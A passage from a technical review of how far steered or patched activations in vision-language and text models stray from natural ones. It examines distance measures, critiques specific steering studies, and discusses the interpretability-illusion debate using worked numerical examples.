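| Local-PCA residual | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The centre of the circle is more typical than any natural point by Mahalanobis distance. It would also pass a test of whether it lies in the convex hull of the natural points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Such circles occur in language models. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes the activations for days of the week in a text-only model as a circle, with one dimension of variation, in a 4,096-dimensional space.

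### Distance to nearby natural activations

The last two rows of the table come from measures that need no assumption about the overall shape. The first is the distance to the closest natural activation:

D(h′) = minᵢ ‖h′ − xᵢ‖

Some researchers use cosine distance, 1 − cos(h′, xᵢ), which ignores length. Both Euclidean and cosine distance assume that the sample covers the natural region densely, which is unrealistic in thousands of dimensions. The distance to the nearest reference activation also shrinks as the sample grows, so results from 1,000 and 100,000 reference activations are not comparable. If the sample includes the unedited activation h, the Euclidean distance cannot exceed ‖δ‖, so every short edit gets a small distance whatever its direction.

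A natural activation close to the edited one may also represent something else. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a network that encodes positions along a curve that folds back on itself, so activations for distant positions can lie close together. Distances along the curve correlated with distances between the resulting behaviours at r = 0.99, compared with r = 0.06 for straight-line distances. An edit intended to produce one answer could therefore land near activations for another. Restricting the reference set to inputs with the intended answer avoids comparing the edit with those activations.

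The local-PCA residual fills the gaps between samples with small flat patches. One takes the natural activation x nearest to h′, finds its neighbours, and applies PCA to them alone. If P is the projection onto the directions in which these neighbours vary, the residual is

D(h′) = ‖(I − P)(h′ − x)‖

This estimates the off-manifold component δ⊥ from the previous section, using the nearest known point of the manifold. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues keep enough directions to explain at least 95% of the local variance. Liu and Chen use the same threshold with 30 neighbours. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) instead choose the number of directions from an estimate of the manifold's dimension. Their data come from text-only models and the image encoder CLIP. They draw neighbours only from unedited activations,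 so edited points that have all drifted the same way cannot make one another look normal. They use the average distance to those neighbours as a local unit of length. They note that the estimate becomes poor where the data are sparse or the manifold curves strongly.

Sparse data severely limit this measure in large models. Thirty neighbours span at most 29 directions, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions, most of the difference between h′ and x usually counts as residual, whether or not it is natural. The measure then nearly matches nearest-neighbour distance, which may explain why the two performed almost identically in Liu and Chen's tests on four text-only language models. Both were poor at identifying interventions that give the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

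The formula can also easily be implemented in two ways. Grant and colleagues describe the residual at the nearest reference sample, but their printed equation takes the minimum over the flat patches at all samples. For the circle of radius 10, the nearest sample to the point (20, 0) is (10, 0), where the tangent is vertical and the residual is 10. But the tangent line 60 degrees further round the circle also passes through (20, 0), so the minimum over all patches is 0. Every point outside the circle lies on a tangent line in this way.

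Even the first version gives a low score to an edit that goes too far along a straight stretch of the manifold. If natural activations lie on the line from (1, 1) to (5, 5), the point (15, 15) has no local-PCA residual. It also passes another test in the same study, the local linear reconstruction error, which measures how well a weighted sum of neighbours can reproduce h′. The weights must sum to 1 but can be negative, so 3.5 × (5, 5) − 2.5 × (1, 1) gives exactly (15, 15).

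### Distance between whole distributions

If the clouds of edited and natural activations have N points each, the earth mover's distance between them is

W = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − h′ⱼ‖

where γᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that moves from xᵢ to h′ⱼ, each point carries weight 1/N, and the minimum is over all ways to turn one cloud into the other. The measure makes no assumption about the shape of either cloud, but it needs samples large enough to represent both.

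If an experimenter adds the same vector v to every activation and compares the results with the original activations, the earth mover's distance is exactly ‖v‖ regardless of direction, so it measures only the length of the edit. The useful comparison is with natural activations of the kind the edit is meant to produce. For their baseline, Grant and colleagues pair each edited activation with the natural one it should approximate, then measure the distance from a natural sample to these counterparts instead of to the edited activations. The baseline therefore includes any real difference between the sample and the target activations, as well as chance variation.

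Because the distance describes the cloud as a whole, it can miss errors in individual activations. If an edit swapped the activations of two photographs, the cloud would stay the same and the distance would be 0, even though each activation would belong to the wrong image. A few extreme activations also have little effect on the distance. One activation in 1,000 that lands 100 away adds at most about 0.1 to W.

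An exact calculation is slow for large samples, so Grant and colleagues approximate it with the Sinkhorn loss from the software package GeomLoss, setting p = 2 and blur = 0.05. When p = 2, GeomLoss by default scores each move as half the squared distance, whereas the equation in the paper uses plain distance. An edit that moves every activation by 4 would therefore score 8 with GeomLoss and 4 with the equation, so a reader who implements the equation could get a very different number from the same data.

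### Measuring at later layers

All the measures so far apply at the edited layer, including to directions that later layers never use. A downstream residual instead examines the activations that the model computes after the edit. For a later layer l, let a_l be the activation, μ_l the natural mean, and P_l the projection onto the principal subspace of natural activations at that layer. The relative residual is

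‖(I − P_l)(a_l − μ_l)‖ / ‖a_l − μ_l‖

and the score is its average over the later layers.

Liu and Chen compute a score of this kind from natural runs that gave the same answer as the edited run. They keep enough directions to cover 99% of the variance, up to a maximum of 256. They apply the score to activations inside the feed-forward networks of text-only models, at the last token. The residual stream would be less suitable because each layer adds to it, so the original edit stays in the sum even if no layer responds to it.

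The score assumes that natural activations at each later layer lie near a flat subspace, so it has the same weakness with curved manifolds as the global-PCA residual. Averaging across layers can also dilute a large departure in a single layer. Measuring at the last token is sensible for detecting effects on a VLM's answer, but it would miss abnormal activity at visual tokens.

### Choices that can reverse a result

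In the three-axis example, the first direction accounts for 96.1% of the variance and the first two for 99.99%, so a threshold of 99% drops the third axis. Liu and Chen's formula would then divide the edit of length 1 along that axis by 2, the smallest standard deviation retained, and its distance would fall from 10 to 0.5. The edit of length 12 along the first axis would still have a distance of 1.2, so the ranking of the two edits would reverse. An edit along the second axis would count as entirely outside the retained subspace at a threshold of 95% and entirely inside it at 99%.

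The number of samples matters as much. The activations used to fit a subspace have zero residual if the subspace keeps all the directions they span. With the earlier sample of 1,000, a new activation would have about 76% of its energy outside the subspace if natural activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions. Comparing edited activations with the sample used for fitting would then make any edit look unnatural. Real activations vary less evenly, so the error is smaller, but measuring it requires held-out activations.

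Fitting directions to a small sample can inflate the share of energy they capture. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) examined 255 pairs of clean and smudged-lens inputs to Qwen3-VL 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. The top 8 directions captured 48.6–53.7% of the energy. Eight directions chosen in advance would capture 0.2% of purely random data, but the right baseline is the 4.7% captured by eight directions fitted to 255 random samples. The real data are still clearly more concentrated than that. The analysis did not subtract the mean first, so the result includes any change common to all pairs. Leaving the mean in would be a mistake in a study of variation around it.

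Pooling visual and text tokens also changes the subspace. The difference between their means becomes a direction of large variation, so an edit that moves a visual token towards the text region appears to follow the manifold. The result could also depend on the layer, because in some VLMs the two modalities are separate in the middle layers but not in the last ones. For mean-difference patching, Grant and colleagues plotted layer 10 but averaged the distance they report over all layers. They add that the distances did not always match how far apart the clouds looked in the plots.

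The inputs in the reference set can be too similar to those in the experiment. Liu and Chen estimated the natural range from the same templated prompts they edited, and they acknowledge that separate natural data would be a stricter reference. In a VLM, the 256 visual tokens of one picture share its lighting, objects and background, so 2,560 tokens from ten pictures provide much weaker evidence than 2,560 independent tokens would. The reference and held-out sets should therefore be split by picture. If tokens from one picture appear in both sets, the held-out tokens will have unusually close neighbours, and edited tokens from new pictures will seem further off-manifold than they are.

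The held-out activations should go through the same calculation as the edited ones. Suppose the edited tokens have a median residual of 36. That is outside the usual range if 95% of held-out natural tokens have residuals below 20, but unremarkable if their median is 35. An edit of the same length in a random direction is a useful second baseline, because it separates the effect of the chosen direction from the effect of length.

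### What a VLM study should report

To reproduce a distance, another group first needs the same edited activations. A study should therefore name the exact model version, its numerical precision, and the images, resolution and prompts. It should state the layer, whether the edit is applied before or after that layer adds its output, which visual or text tokens the edit changes, and whether the edit continues while the model generates its answer. It must also give the edit's formula, the strength α and the length of the steering vector.

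The study should describe the reference set by its source, the number of pictures and tokens, any restriction to a particular answer or object, and the split between fitted and held-out pictures. It should give the full formula and settings for the distance, including the number of neighbours, the variance kept, whether the mean is subtracted, and the order of averaging over tokens, pictures and layers. It should show the distances for edited and held-out activations as distributions, because a mean can hide a few tokens that moved very far. If the researchers chose the layer or steering strength by search, they should also report results for the alternatives.

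Sharing code and saved reference activations would resolve most of the remaining ambiguities, but not all. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different graphics processor, some detection scores changed by up to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to differences in the computed principal directions and in the training of DAS. A VLM study that computes principal directions or trains DAS should repeat the calculation with several random seeds and report the hardware.

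## Off-manifold effects reported in vision-language models

Several VLM studies report that steering too strongly, or with the wrong combination of features, damages a model's answers. Some attribute the damage to activations leaving the manifold. They infer this almost entirely from the answers, and no VLM study appears to have published how far its steered activations are from natural ones in the full activation space.

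### Combining two sets of features in Qwen3-VL

*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* makes the most explicit claim of off-manifold effects. In it, Yunpeng Zhou steers Qwen3-VL 8B with SAE features on seven types of question about synthetic pictures of coloured shapes on a 4 × 4 grid, including counting, spatial relations and completing a colour pattern. To choose a layer, Zhou trained linear probes to identify the question type from activations averaged over all tokens. Accuracy peaked at 99.37% at layer 21 of 36. The average includes the question's tokens, and each type has its own wording, so the probe may have identified the type without using the picture.

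The SAE at layer 21 has 32,768 features and keeps the 32 largest feature amounts for each activation. Zhou scored each feature by the difference between its mean amounts in two groups of inputs, divided by their pooled standard deviation. The "Pattern" set holds features that score highly for one reasoning task compared with the others. The "Global" set holds features that separate complex reasoning from plain captioning. One edit doubles the Pattern features, and the other halves every feature in either set. Both edits apply to all image tokens and are matched in average length.

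The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and the share of answers that changed, whether for better or worse. For synthetic questions, the Qwen3-VL results are from the test split and the other three models' results are from the training split. For the four outside benchmarks, Zhou reused the features found on the synthetic pictures.

| Model and questions | Pattern × 2: accuracy | Pattern × 2: changed | Union × 0.5: accuracy | Union × 0.5: changed |
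|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, synthetic | +0.37 | 11.43% | −1.71 | 14.90% |
| InternVL3.5 8B, synthetic | −1.30 | 13.89% | −1.83 | 17.43% |
| Phi-4-MM, synthetic | +0.62 | 19.85% | −2.15 | 21.78% |
| Gemma-3n E4B, synthetic | +0.63 | 22.68% | −2.65 | 23.77% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, NLVR2 | +2.54 | 4.83% | −6.29 | 6.72% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, VSR | +1.37 | 11.50% | −4.53 | 14.17% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, SNLI-VE | −0.33 | 5.35% | −3.18 | 11.31% |
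| Qwen3-VL 8B, CLEVR | +1.53 | 21.50% | −2.68 | 22.36% |

The changes in accuracy on synthetic questions are small compared with sampling error. If an edit changes a share c of n answers, the standard error of the change in accuracy is at most √(c/n). For Qwen3-VL with n = 600, this limit is 1.4 points for the Pattern edit and 1.6 for the union. Zhou pooled five samples of 600, but the test split has only 1,500 questions, so the samples overlap heavily. On all 1,500 questions, the Pattern edit changed accuracy by +0.22 points (about 3 more correct answers), with a standard error of at most 0.8, and the union changed it by −2.33 points (about 35 fewer), with a standard error of at most 1.0. The gain from the Pattern edit is indistinguishable from zero, but the loss from the union is probably real.

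The loss is much clearer on the outside benchmarks, which have 1,500 questions each. On NLVR2, where the model judges statements about pairs of photographs, the union's effect is about ten standard errors from zero and the Pattern set's gain is more than four. On the other three benchmarks, the Pattern set's effect is within two standard errors of zero.

### Whether the union left the manifold

Zhou concludes that the two sets interfere with each other and that their union drives activations off the manifold. But the edits also differ in sign. The paper's Equation 6 adds (s − 1) times the features' contribution for a factor s, so the Pattern edit strengthens features and the union edit, which uses a factor of 0.5, weakens them. Zhou does not mention this difference in the main text or the appendix, and does not report multiplying the union by 1.5, which would have given an edit of the same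 length with the same sign as the Pattern edit.

Another experiment in the paper set the Pattern features to zero, which subtracts exactly what doubling them adds, so the two edits have the same length and opposite directions. Zeroing the features changed 57.0% of the answers and doubling them changed about 11%, which indicates that the sign of the edit matters a great deal. Removing the union changed 77.0%. If the model depends this heavily on the features, halving them could well reduce accuracy even if the result were perfectly natural. The paper does not report the effect of amplifying the union, which would help distinguish interference from loss of information.

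The code also may not follow Equation 6. At s = 1.00 the equation makes no edit, yet the paper reports a loss of 16.0 points at layer 10, possibly because the code replaced the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. The loss grew to 25.5 points at s = 0.20 and stayed near 16 between 0.55 and 1.00, which would fit a fixed loss from reconstruction plus a further loss from weakening the features. Zhou instead treats s = 0.20 as a weak edit that acts like noise, although under Equation 6 that value removes 80% of each feature.

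The paper does not measure the distance between edited and natural activations. Its appendix describes "drift", the share of answers that changed, as a "reliable first-order proxy" for departure from the manifold. But natural activations can also change answers. If an experimenter replaced all the activations for a picture of three circles with those for a picture of four, the answer to a counting question should change, even though every activation would be natural. The controls are also a problem for the proxy. When Zhou permuted the feature sets, the doubled and halved versions changed 15.41% and 14.73% of answers on the training questions. The original union changed 14.73%, so by this measure it was no further from the manifold than the permuted sets.

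The geometric explanation is also inconclusive. The average contributions of the two sets have a cosine similarity of −0.33, and Zhou argues that they partly cancel, so that the useful signal shrinks and normalisation amplifies the remaining noise. But the calibration gave the two edits equal lengths. Under Equation 6, this means that the union's contribution is about twice as long as the Pattern set's, so it has not vanished. If the contributions did cancel completely, the edit would leave the activation unchanged and therefore on the manifold. Normalisation also divides signal and noise by the same number, so it cannot change their ratio.

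Doubling a single feature seems more likely than halving it to produce an unnatural value. An SAE feature is absent from most activations, so half its usual amount lies between zero and the usual amount, which both occur naturally, while twice the amount may exceed anything the model produces. The combination of halved features could still be unnatural, but Zhou found that the Global features were almost always active when the Pattern features were, so activity in both sets at once is ordinary. The experiment gives good evidence that the union edit lowers accuracy, but no direct evidence that it moves activations off the manifold.

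### Too much steering in hallucination reduction

Edits meant to reduce hallucination can also add objects. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, argue that existing methods intervene at too many steps and take too little account of how much correction each step needs. Their alternative, BRACS, computes how strongly the token being generated attends to the image. In 500 captions from LLaVA-1.5 7B, about 28% of the object words with the least image attention were hallucinated, compared with 9–12% of those with more.

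BRACS steers only if the attention score a, taken before the softmax that turns scores into attention weights, is below a threshold τ. It then adds the shortest vector that raises the score to the threshold,

θ = (τ − a)g / ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. With a = −7, τ = −5 and ‖g‖ = 0.5, for example, the correction has length 2/0.5 = 4. At a = −5.5 it has length 1, and above −5 there is none. On 500 photographs, the method lowered CHAIR_s from 47.8 to 40.0 when LLaVA chose the most probable token at each step.

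To show the effect of constant steering, Jana and colleagues removed the threshold and corrected every step. In their one example, the caption for a photograph of a yellow bus gained a pink cup, two potted plants and a traffic light. They do not give the strength of the constant edit. They describe it as the limit in which τ goes to infinity, but in that limit their formula gives an infinitely long correction. The comparison may therefore reflect the size of the edits as much as their frequency. BRACS itself steers often, editing an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers it could edit on 500 POPE questions.

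The evidence for flipped answers comes from methods other than simply adding a constant vector to the hidden states. Among 3,000 POPE questions in the adversarial setting, Jana and colleagues found 28 where the unsteered model and BRACS both correctly answered "yes" but at least one of four competing methods answered "no". Those four methods alter attention or contrast the model's output probabilities with those from a second run. The count excludes questions that BRACS got wrong, so it is not an error rate for the other methods.

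The tests of BRACS's own settings are more informative because they cover the whole adversarial split. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so accuracy and F1 together determine how often the model answered "yes" when the object was present and when it was absent. The last two columns below are calculated this way. BRACS normally uses τ = −5 and starts at layer 12.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Accuracy | F1 | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
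|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 83.57 | 82.07 | 75% | 8% |
| τ = −5, from layer 12 | 83.67 | 83.03 | 80% | 13% |
| τ = −3, from layer 12 | 79.80 | 81.40 | 88% | 29% |
| τ = −5, from layer 6 | 73.53 | 77.37 | 90% | 43% |
| τ = −5, from layer 0 | 64.90 | 59.24 | 51% | 21% |

A higher threshold makes the corrections larger and more frequent, and the model then answers "yes" for far more objects that are absent. This could happen without any unnatural activation, because more attention to the image may make the model more likely to answer "yes" whether or not it detects the object. Steering from layer 0 looks more like general disruption, because the model also misses half of the objects that are present. Qwen-VL-Chat was much less sensitive to the starting layer. Steering it from layer 0 instead of layer 9 lowered F1 by only 0.58 points.

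BRACS's edits can also affect later steps. The steered vector determines the keys and values that the model stores and later tokens attend to. When Jana and colleagues applied the correction only to the query, which the model does not store, CHAIR_s fell by 1.8 points instead of 7.8. An excessive correction could therefore affect the rest of a caption, including steps that needed no correction.

Changes in hallucination often come with broader changes in the text. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that two other steering methods, VTI and Nullu, alter the length of captions or the mix of words in them. These side effects are a reason for caution, but like hallucination, they are properties of the output. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* states that steering does not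 appear to break the models' behaviour, but this reassuring result is also based on output, in this case the descriptions the models generated.

### Steering towards natural regions

If leaving the manifold is what harms the output, edits that aim for a region full of natural activations should work better than edits along a fixed direction. *Through the LENS*, by Kachko, Lapid and colleagues, compares the two in LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B. At each of three layers per model, they fitted 8,192 small clouds to activations from photographs and captions. Each cloud is a Gaussian distribution with a centre μ and ten main directions of variation. Steering moves an activation part of the way to a chosen centre:

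h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ

For 100 clouds with a recognisable concept, the researchers steered the model at 15 strengths. A language model judged whether each output expressed the concept and was fluent, giving a combined score between 0 and 2. The researchers used each concept's best score across all strengths, so the results compare the methods after tuning. At layer 8 of LLaVA, with edits to image tokens and concepts from mostly visual clouds, the median score was 1.307 for local centres, 0.227 for SAE directions and 0.094 for difference-in-means vectors.

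The choice between a local centre and a global direction does not fully explain the gap. Kachko and colleagues computed the difference-in-means vectors from 72 pairs of sentence templates and added them to image tokens. At layer 8 of LLaVA, either images or text accounted for at least 80% of the activations in each of the 8,192 clouds, so a direction taken from text may have little to do with how visual tokens vary in that layer. At layer 16, local centres scored 1.261 against 0.194 for difference-in-means vectors on visual concepts and edits to image tokens. Their advantage was much smaller on text concepts and edits to text tokens, where the vectors came from the same kind of token they were added to (0.806 against 0.409).

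Global vectors taken from images can also work. Savietto and colleagues averaged activations from synthetic pictures of a single coloured shape and used the results to change colours in 60 real photographs. The synthetic pictures had one shade of each colour, whereas the photographs had complex lighting and varied shades. Kachko and colleagues found that difference-in-means often beat the local centres for text concepts in the late layers of the models they studied. They suggest that a fixed vector can push the activation harder when little computation remains before the output.

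One of their results counts against a simple link between leaving the natural region and failing. At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving image tokens towards the centres of mostly textual clouds scored 1.244, nearly as high as moving them towards visual ones. The textual edits moved image tokens towards regions with few or no image tokens, yet the model still wrote fluently about the intended concept.

Steering towards a natural region can still give an unnatural result, because moving every image token towards the same centre can produce a set of tokens that no picture would produce. Kachko and colleagues could have computed how typical each steered activation was, since the fitted clouds define a probability density, but they do not report this.

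A robot-control study does look at where steered activations end up. Vision-language-action models join a VLM to an "action expert", a network trained to turn the VLM's representations into movements. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steer the action expert and leave the VLM alone, so their evidence is about a neighbouring system. They record activations from 15 attempts at a task and fit one filter to the successes and one to the failures. A filter of this kind, called a conceptor, keeps directions in which activations vary a lot and shrinks the others. A direction with variance λ is multiplied by

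λ / (λ + α⁻²)

where α sets how strict the filter is. With α = 1, a variance of 9 gives a factor of 0.9, and a variance of 0.1 gives 0.09.

The method then combines the filters to keep directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. If a direction has a factor of 0.9 for successes and 0.2 for failures, the combined factor is 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.8 − 1), or about 0.73. If the factor is 0.9 for both, the combined factor is about 0.10. The edit is h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh, where C is the combined filter and β is the steering strength. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, this edit raised the success rate of the model π₀.₅ from 43% to 80%, measured over 30 new attempts per task. Adding a difference-in-means vector raised it by only 4 points.

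Miao and colleagues projected the activations onto the two directions that best separate unsteered successes from unsteered failures. Steering moved the average activation towards the region of unsteered successes. When a steered robot succeeded, its activations followed the path of unsteered successes throughout the attempt. When it failed, they moved only part of the way towards that path or returned to the path of unsteered failures.

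The match between region and outcome is a correlation, and causation could run in either direction. Once a robot has grasped the mug, its camera shows a scene like those in other successful attempts, so its activations will resemble theirs. The projection also shows only two of 1,024 dimensions, chosen because they separate the outcomes. It cannot reveal a departure in the other dimensions, which this edit might well cause. According to the researchers, the combined filter keeps a subspace with only about 1% of the dimensions. Components in most other directions therefore shrink to nearly 1 − β of their size, or 70% at β = 0.3.

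### Direct comparisons with natural activations

Among studies of VLMs, *SteerVLM* (2025) comes closest to measuring off-manifold effects directly. It compared activations for a target prompt, for a prompt with the opposite meaning and for the steered model. On most of the ten dimensions where the two prompts differed most, steering moved the average activation towards the target. This confirms that the edit worked as designed, but the comparison left out thousands of other dimensions, on which the edit could have moved activations far from any natural ones.

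A fuller measurement is lacking but technically feasible. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) computes the Mahalanobis distance separately at each token position in vision-language-action models to detect situations unlike those in the training data. Researchers could apply the same calculation to steered activations. The distances that Avitan and colleagues use in CLIP do not provide this measurement, because CLIP does not generate answers.

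*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a simple check on Gemma 3 in a text task, comparing edited activations with the unedited ones at the same positions. Cosine similarity stayed above 0.99, and the ratio of lengths stayed between 0.91 and 1.10. Across 3,000 trials, the middle 90% of natural pairs had similarities of 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11. The researchers conclude that their edits remained within the natural range. The figures support this for length, but the similarity bound is too loose to confirm it for direction, since a similarity of 0.992 would be above 0.99 and still fall outside the natural range.

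Similarities this close to 1 also suggest that all activations at a position share a large common part, which makes cosine similarity insensitive to the differences between them. The same study patched activations at two neighbouring token positions, both of which had a similarity of 0.999 to the unedited activations before patching. Patching restored 24.3% of the model's original confidence at one position and none at the other, so the size of the shift could not account for the effect.

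## When leaving the manifold changes the computation

An edited activation can lie far from every natural one without changing the answer or the computation that produces it, and one that lies fairly close can produce the expected answer through units that no ordinary input would activate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls a departure from the natural distribution harmless if it leaves the claim behind an experiment intact, and pernicious if it undermines that claim. The evidence on how to distinguish harmless from pernicious departures comes from small constructed networks and text-only language models, not VLMs.

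### Changes that later layers ignore

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) maps the activation h = (2, 1, 3) to Wh = (3, 3). Adding v = (5, −5, 0) changes the activation to (7, −4, 3), but the output is still (3, 3), because the first row sums the first two entries and their changes cancel. Adding any multiple of v, however large, also leaves the output unchanged. The vectors that W maps to zero form its null space. If W is the only part of the model that takes h as input, adding a vector from the null space cannot affect the model's answer, however unnatural the activation becomes.

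Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to any later computation. Let ψ be everything the model computes from the edited layer onwards and X a set of activations. The behavioural null-space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

This set need not be a flat subspace. If a unit switches on only when its input exceeds 1, and its natural input is 0, then raising the input by 0.6 has no effect, but raising it by 1.2 turns the unit on. A weak edit can therefore be harmless even when a stronger edit in the same direction is not.

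An edit can also be harmless because later layers use only coarse information from an activation. Suppose they use only the sign of one entry, and that entry is 5 on some inputs and 1 on others. Copying the 1 into a run that had a 5 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive.

The size of the null-space depends on where the edit happens. In GPT-2 small, a text-only model with 124 million parameters, the feed-forward network in each layer computes 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix then reduces to 768. The null-space of that matrix therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes within it have no effect on anything later. But when Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) examined the residual stream after layer 8 of the same model in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, they found no direction without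 an effect on later components. Most VLM steering edits the residual stream, so it is unsafe to assume that the off-manifold part of such an edit has no effect.

### The expected answer through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues built a network small enough to check by hand. An activation h has four entries, and three units read it. Each unit outputs zero if its total is negative:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

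u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations. The class A mean minus the class B mean is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding v to the class B activations should make the network assign them to class A.

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
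| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + v = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + v = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds on both inputs. On B₁ it works entirely through u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations. This makes u₃ a hidden pathway, meaning one that is active only under an intervention. On B₂ the same edit produces exactly the unit values of A₁, so the rest of the network computes what it would for a real member of class A.

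Both edited activations are equally far off the manifold. Each is 0.87 from the nearest class A activation and 0.5 from the line through A₁ and A₂, so no measure based on these distances could show that only one success used the natural mechanism.

Grant and colleagues propose moving the edited activation back among the natural ones to see whether the effect survives. Here both edited activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint between A₁ and A₂, where the sum is 0 and the class A decision disappears. They take such a disappearance as confirmation that divergence drove the effect, but the decision also disappears for B₂, where the natural unit produced it. The network does not assign the midpoint to class A even though it is the average of two class A activations, so in this example the projection removes successes produced by the natural unit along with those caused by divergence.

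### A change the test does not look for

An edit can also pass one test and alter behaviour elsewhere. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number c that stands for the context:

score of A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

score of B = 0.25

score of C = u₃ + c − 1

The network gives the answer with the highest score and chooses A if A and B tie. For B₁ + v, the score of A is 0.25 and the score of C is c − 0.5. The network therefore answers A at c = 0, as the experimenter intended, but C at c = 1. Without an edit, none of the four natural activations leads to C until c exceeds 1.25, so the edit makes the network answer C in a range of contexts where it otherwise never would. An experimenter who tests only at c = 0 would miss this and report that the edit worked.

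Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every context, which is impossible for a language model, but they recommend testing at least several. An equivalent edit in a VLM would correct its answers to counting questions but also change its answers about colour. A counting benchmark would not detect the colour change.

### Why harm depends on the claim

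The table supports the claim that adding v makes the network answer A. But the success on B₁ is no evidence that the network ordinarily separates A from B by moving along v, because u₃ plays no part in natural decisions. An engineer who only wants fewer hallucinated objects can accept a hidden pathway, provided that the edit behaves well in all the contexts that matter, but a researcher who uses the same edit to argue that a VLM stores object identity in a certain direction cannot accept one.

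Even a change inside the null-space can undermine some claims. In the matrix example, the product of the first weight and the first entry rose from 2 to 7 although the output stayed at (3, 3), so a claim about that weight's contribution would be wrong. An edit that doesn't change the final answer may still change an intermediate layer, which matters to a claim about that layer. A researcher who wants to show that a direction is null also has to edit it on purpose. For these reasons, Grant and colleagues do not offer a complete list of harmless departures.

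### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a search for a meaningful subspace can find a hidden pathway and present it as the model's own variable. Their construction combines two directions. One is causally disconnected: it differs between the two inputs, but later computation ignores it. The other is dormant: it would change the output, but it takes the same value on both inputs. Patching along either alone does nothing. Patching along their sum,

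v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2,

measures the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one.

Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden units h = (x, 0, x) and the output y = 2h₂ + h₃. The network copies its input through h₃, while h₁ does not affect the output and h₂ is always zero. Copying h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives h = (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as expected. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 between the same runs gives h = (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two patches have identical scores, but the second changes the output through h₂, which natural inputs never activate. Distance from the manifold would be a misleading test here, because the patch through h₃ ends farther from the line of natural activations (t, 0, t), at 2.83, than the patch through h₂, at 2.45.

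They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, say Mary and John, and breaks off before naming the person John gives something to. The model completes it with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the feed-forward network in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction for name position, once in that feed-forward network and once in the residual stream after it. They tested both directions on sentences with new names and templates. The table shows the average fall in the model's log-odds preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original, and how often the patched model predicted the wrong name. A fall of 100% would make the two names equally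 likely.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in preference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the feed-forward network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden values of the feed-forward network | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
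| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feed-forward network, most of the effect depends on the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero (its null-space part). Replacing all the hidden values with natural ones has no such effect and slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect when its null-space part is removed. (Nothing in the residual stream is strictly null, so "null" there means ignored by the three attention heads that copy the name.) Makelov and colleagues also replaced the network's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the trained feed-forward one, so it is hard to interpret such a direction as something the model learned.

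In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, accept that the geometry will be common, since natural activations usually vary in some directions that the next layer ignores. But they reject the word "illusion" for it and argue that the evidence of harm in real models is weak. In their view, finding a patch that yields the wrong name only 4.2% of the time amounts to finding nothing. They also criticise the measure of preference because it can exaggerate small changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured preference for that name falls by about 50%, although the probability has hardly changed.

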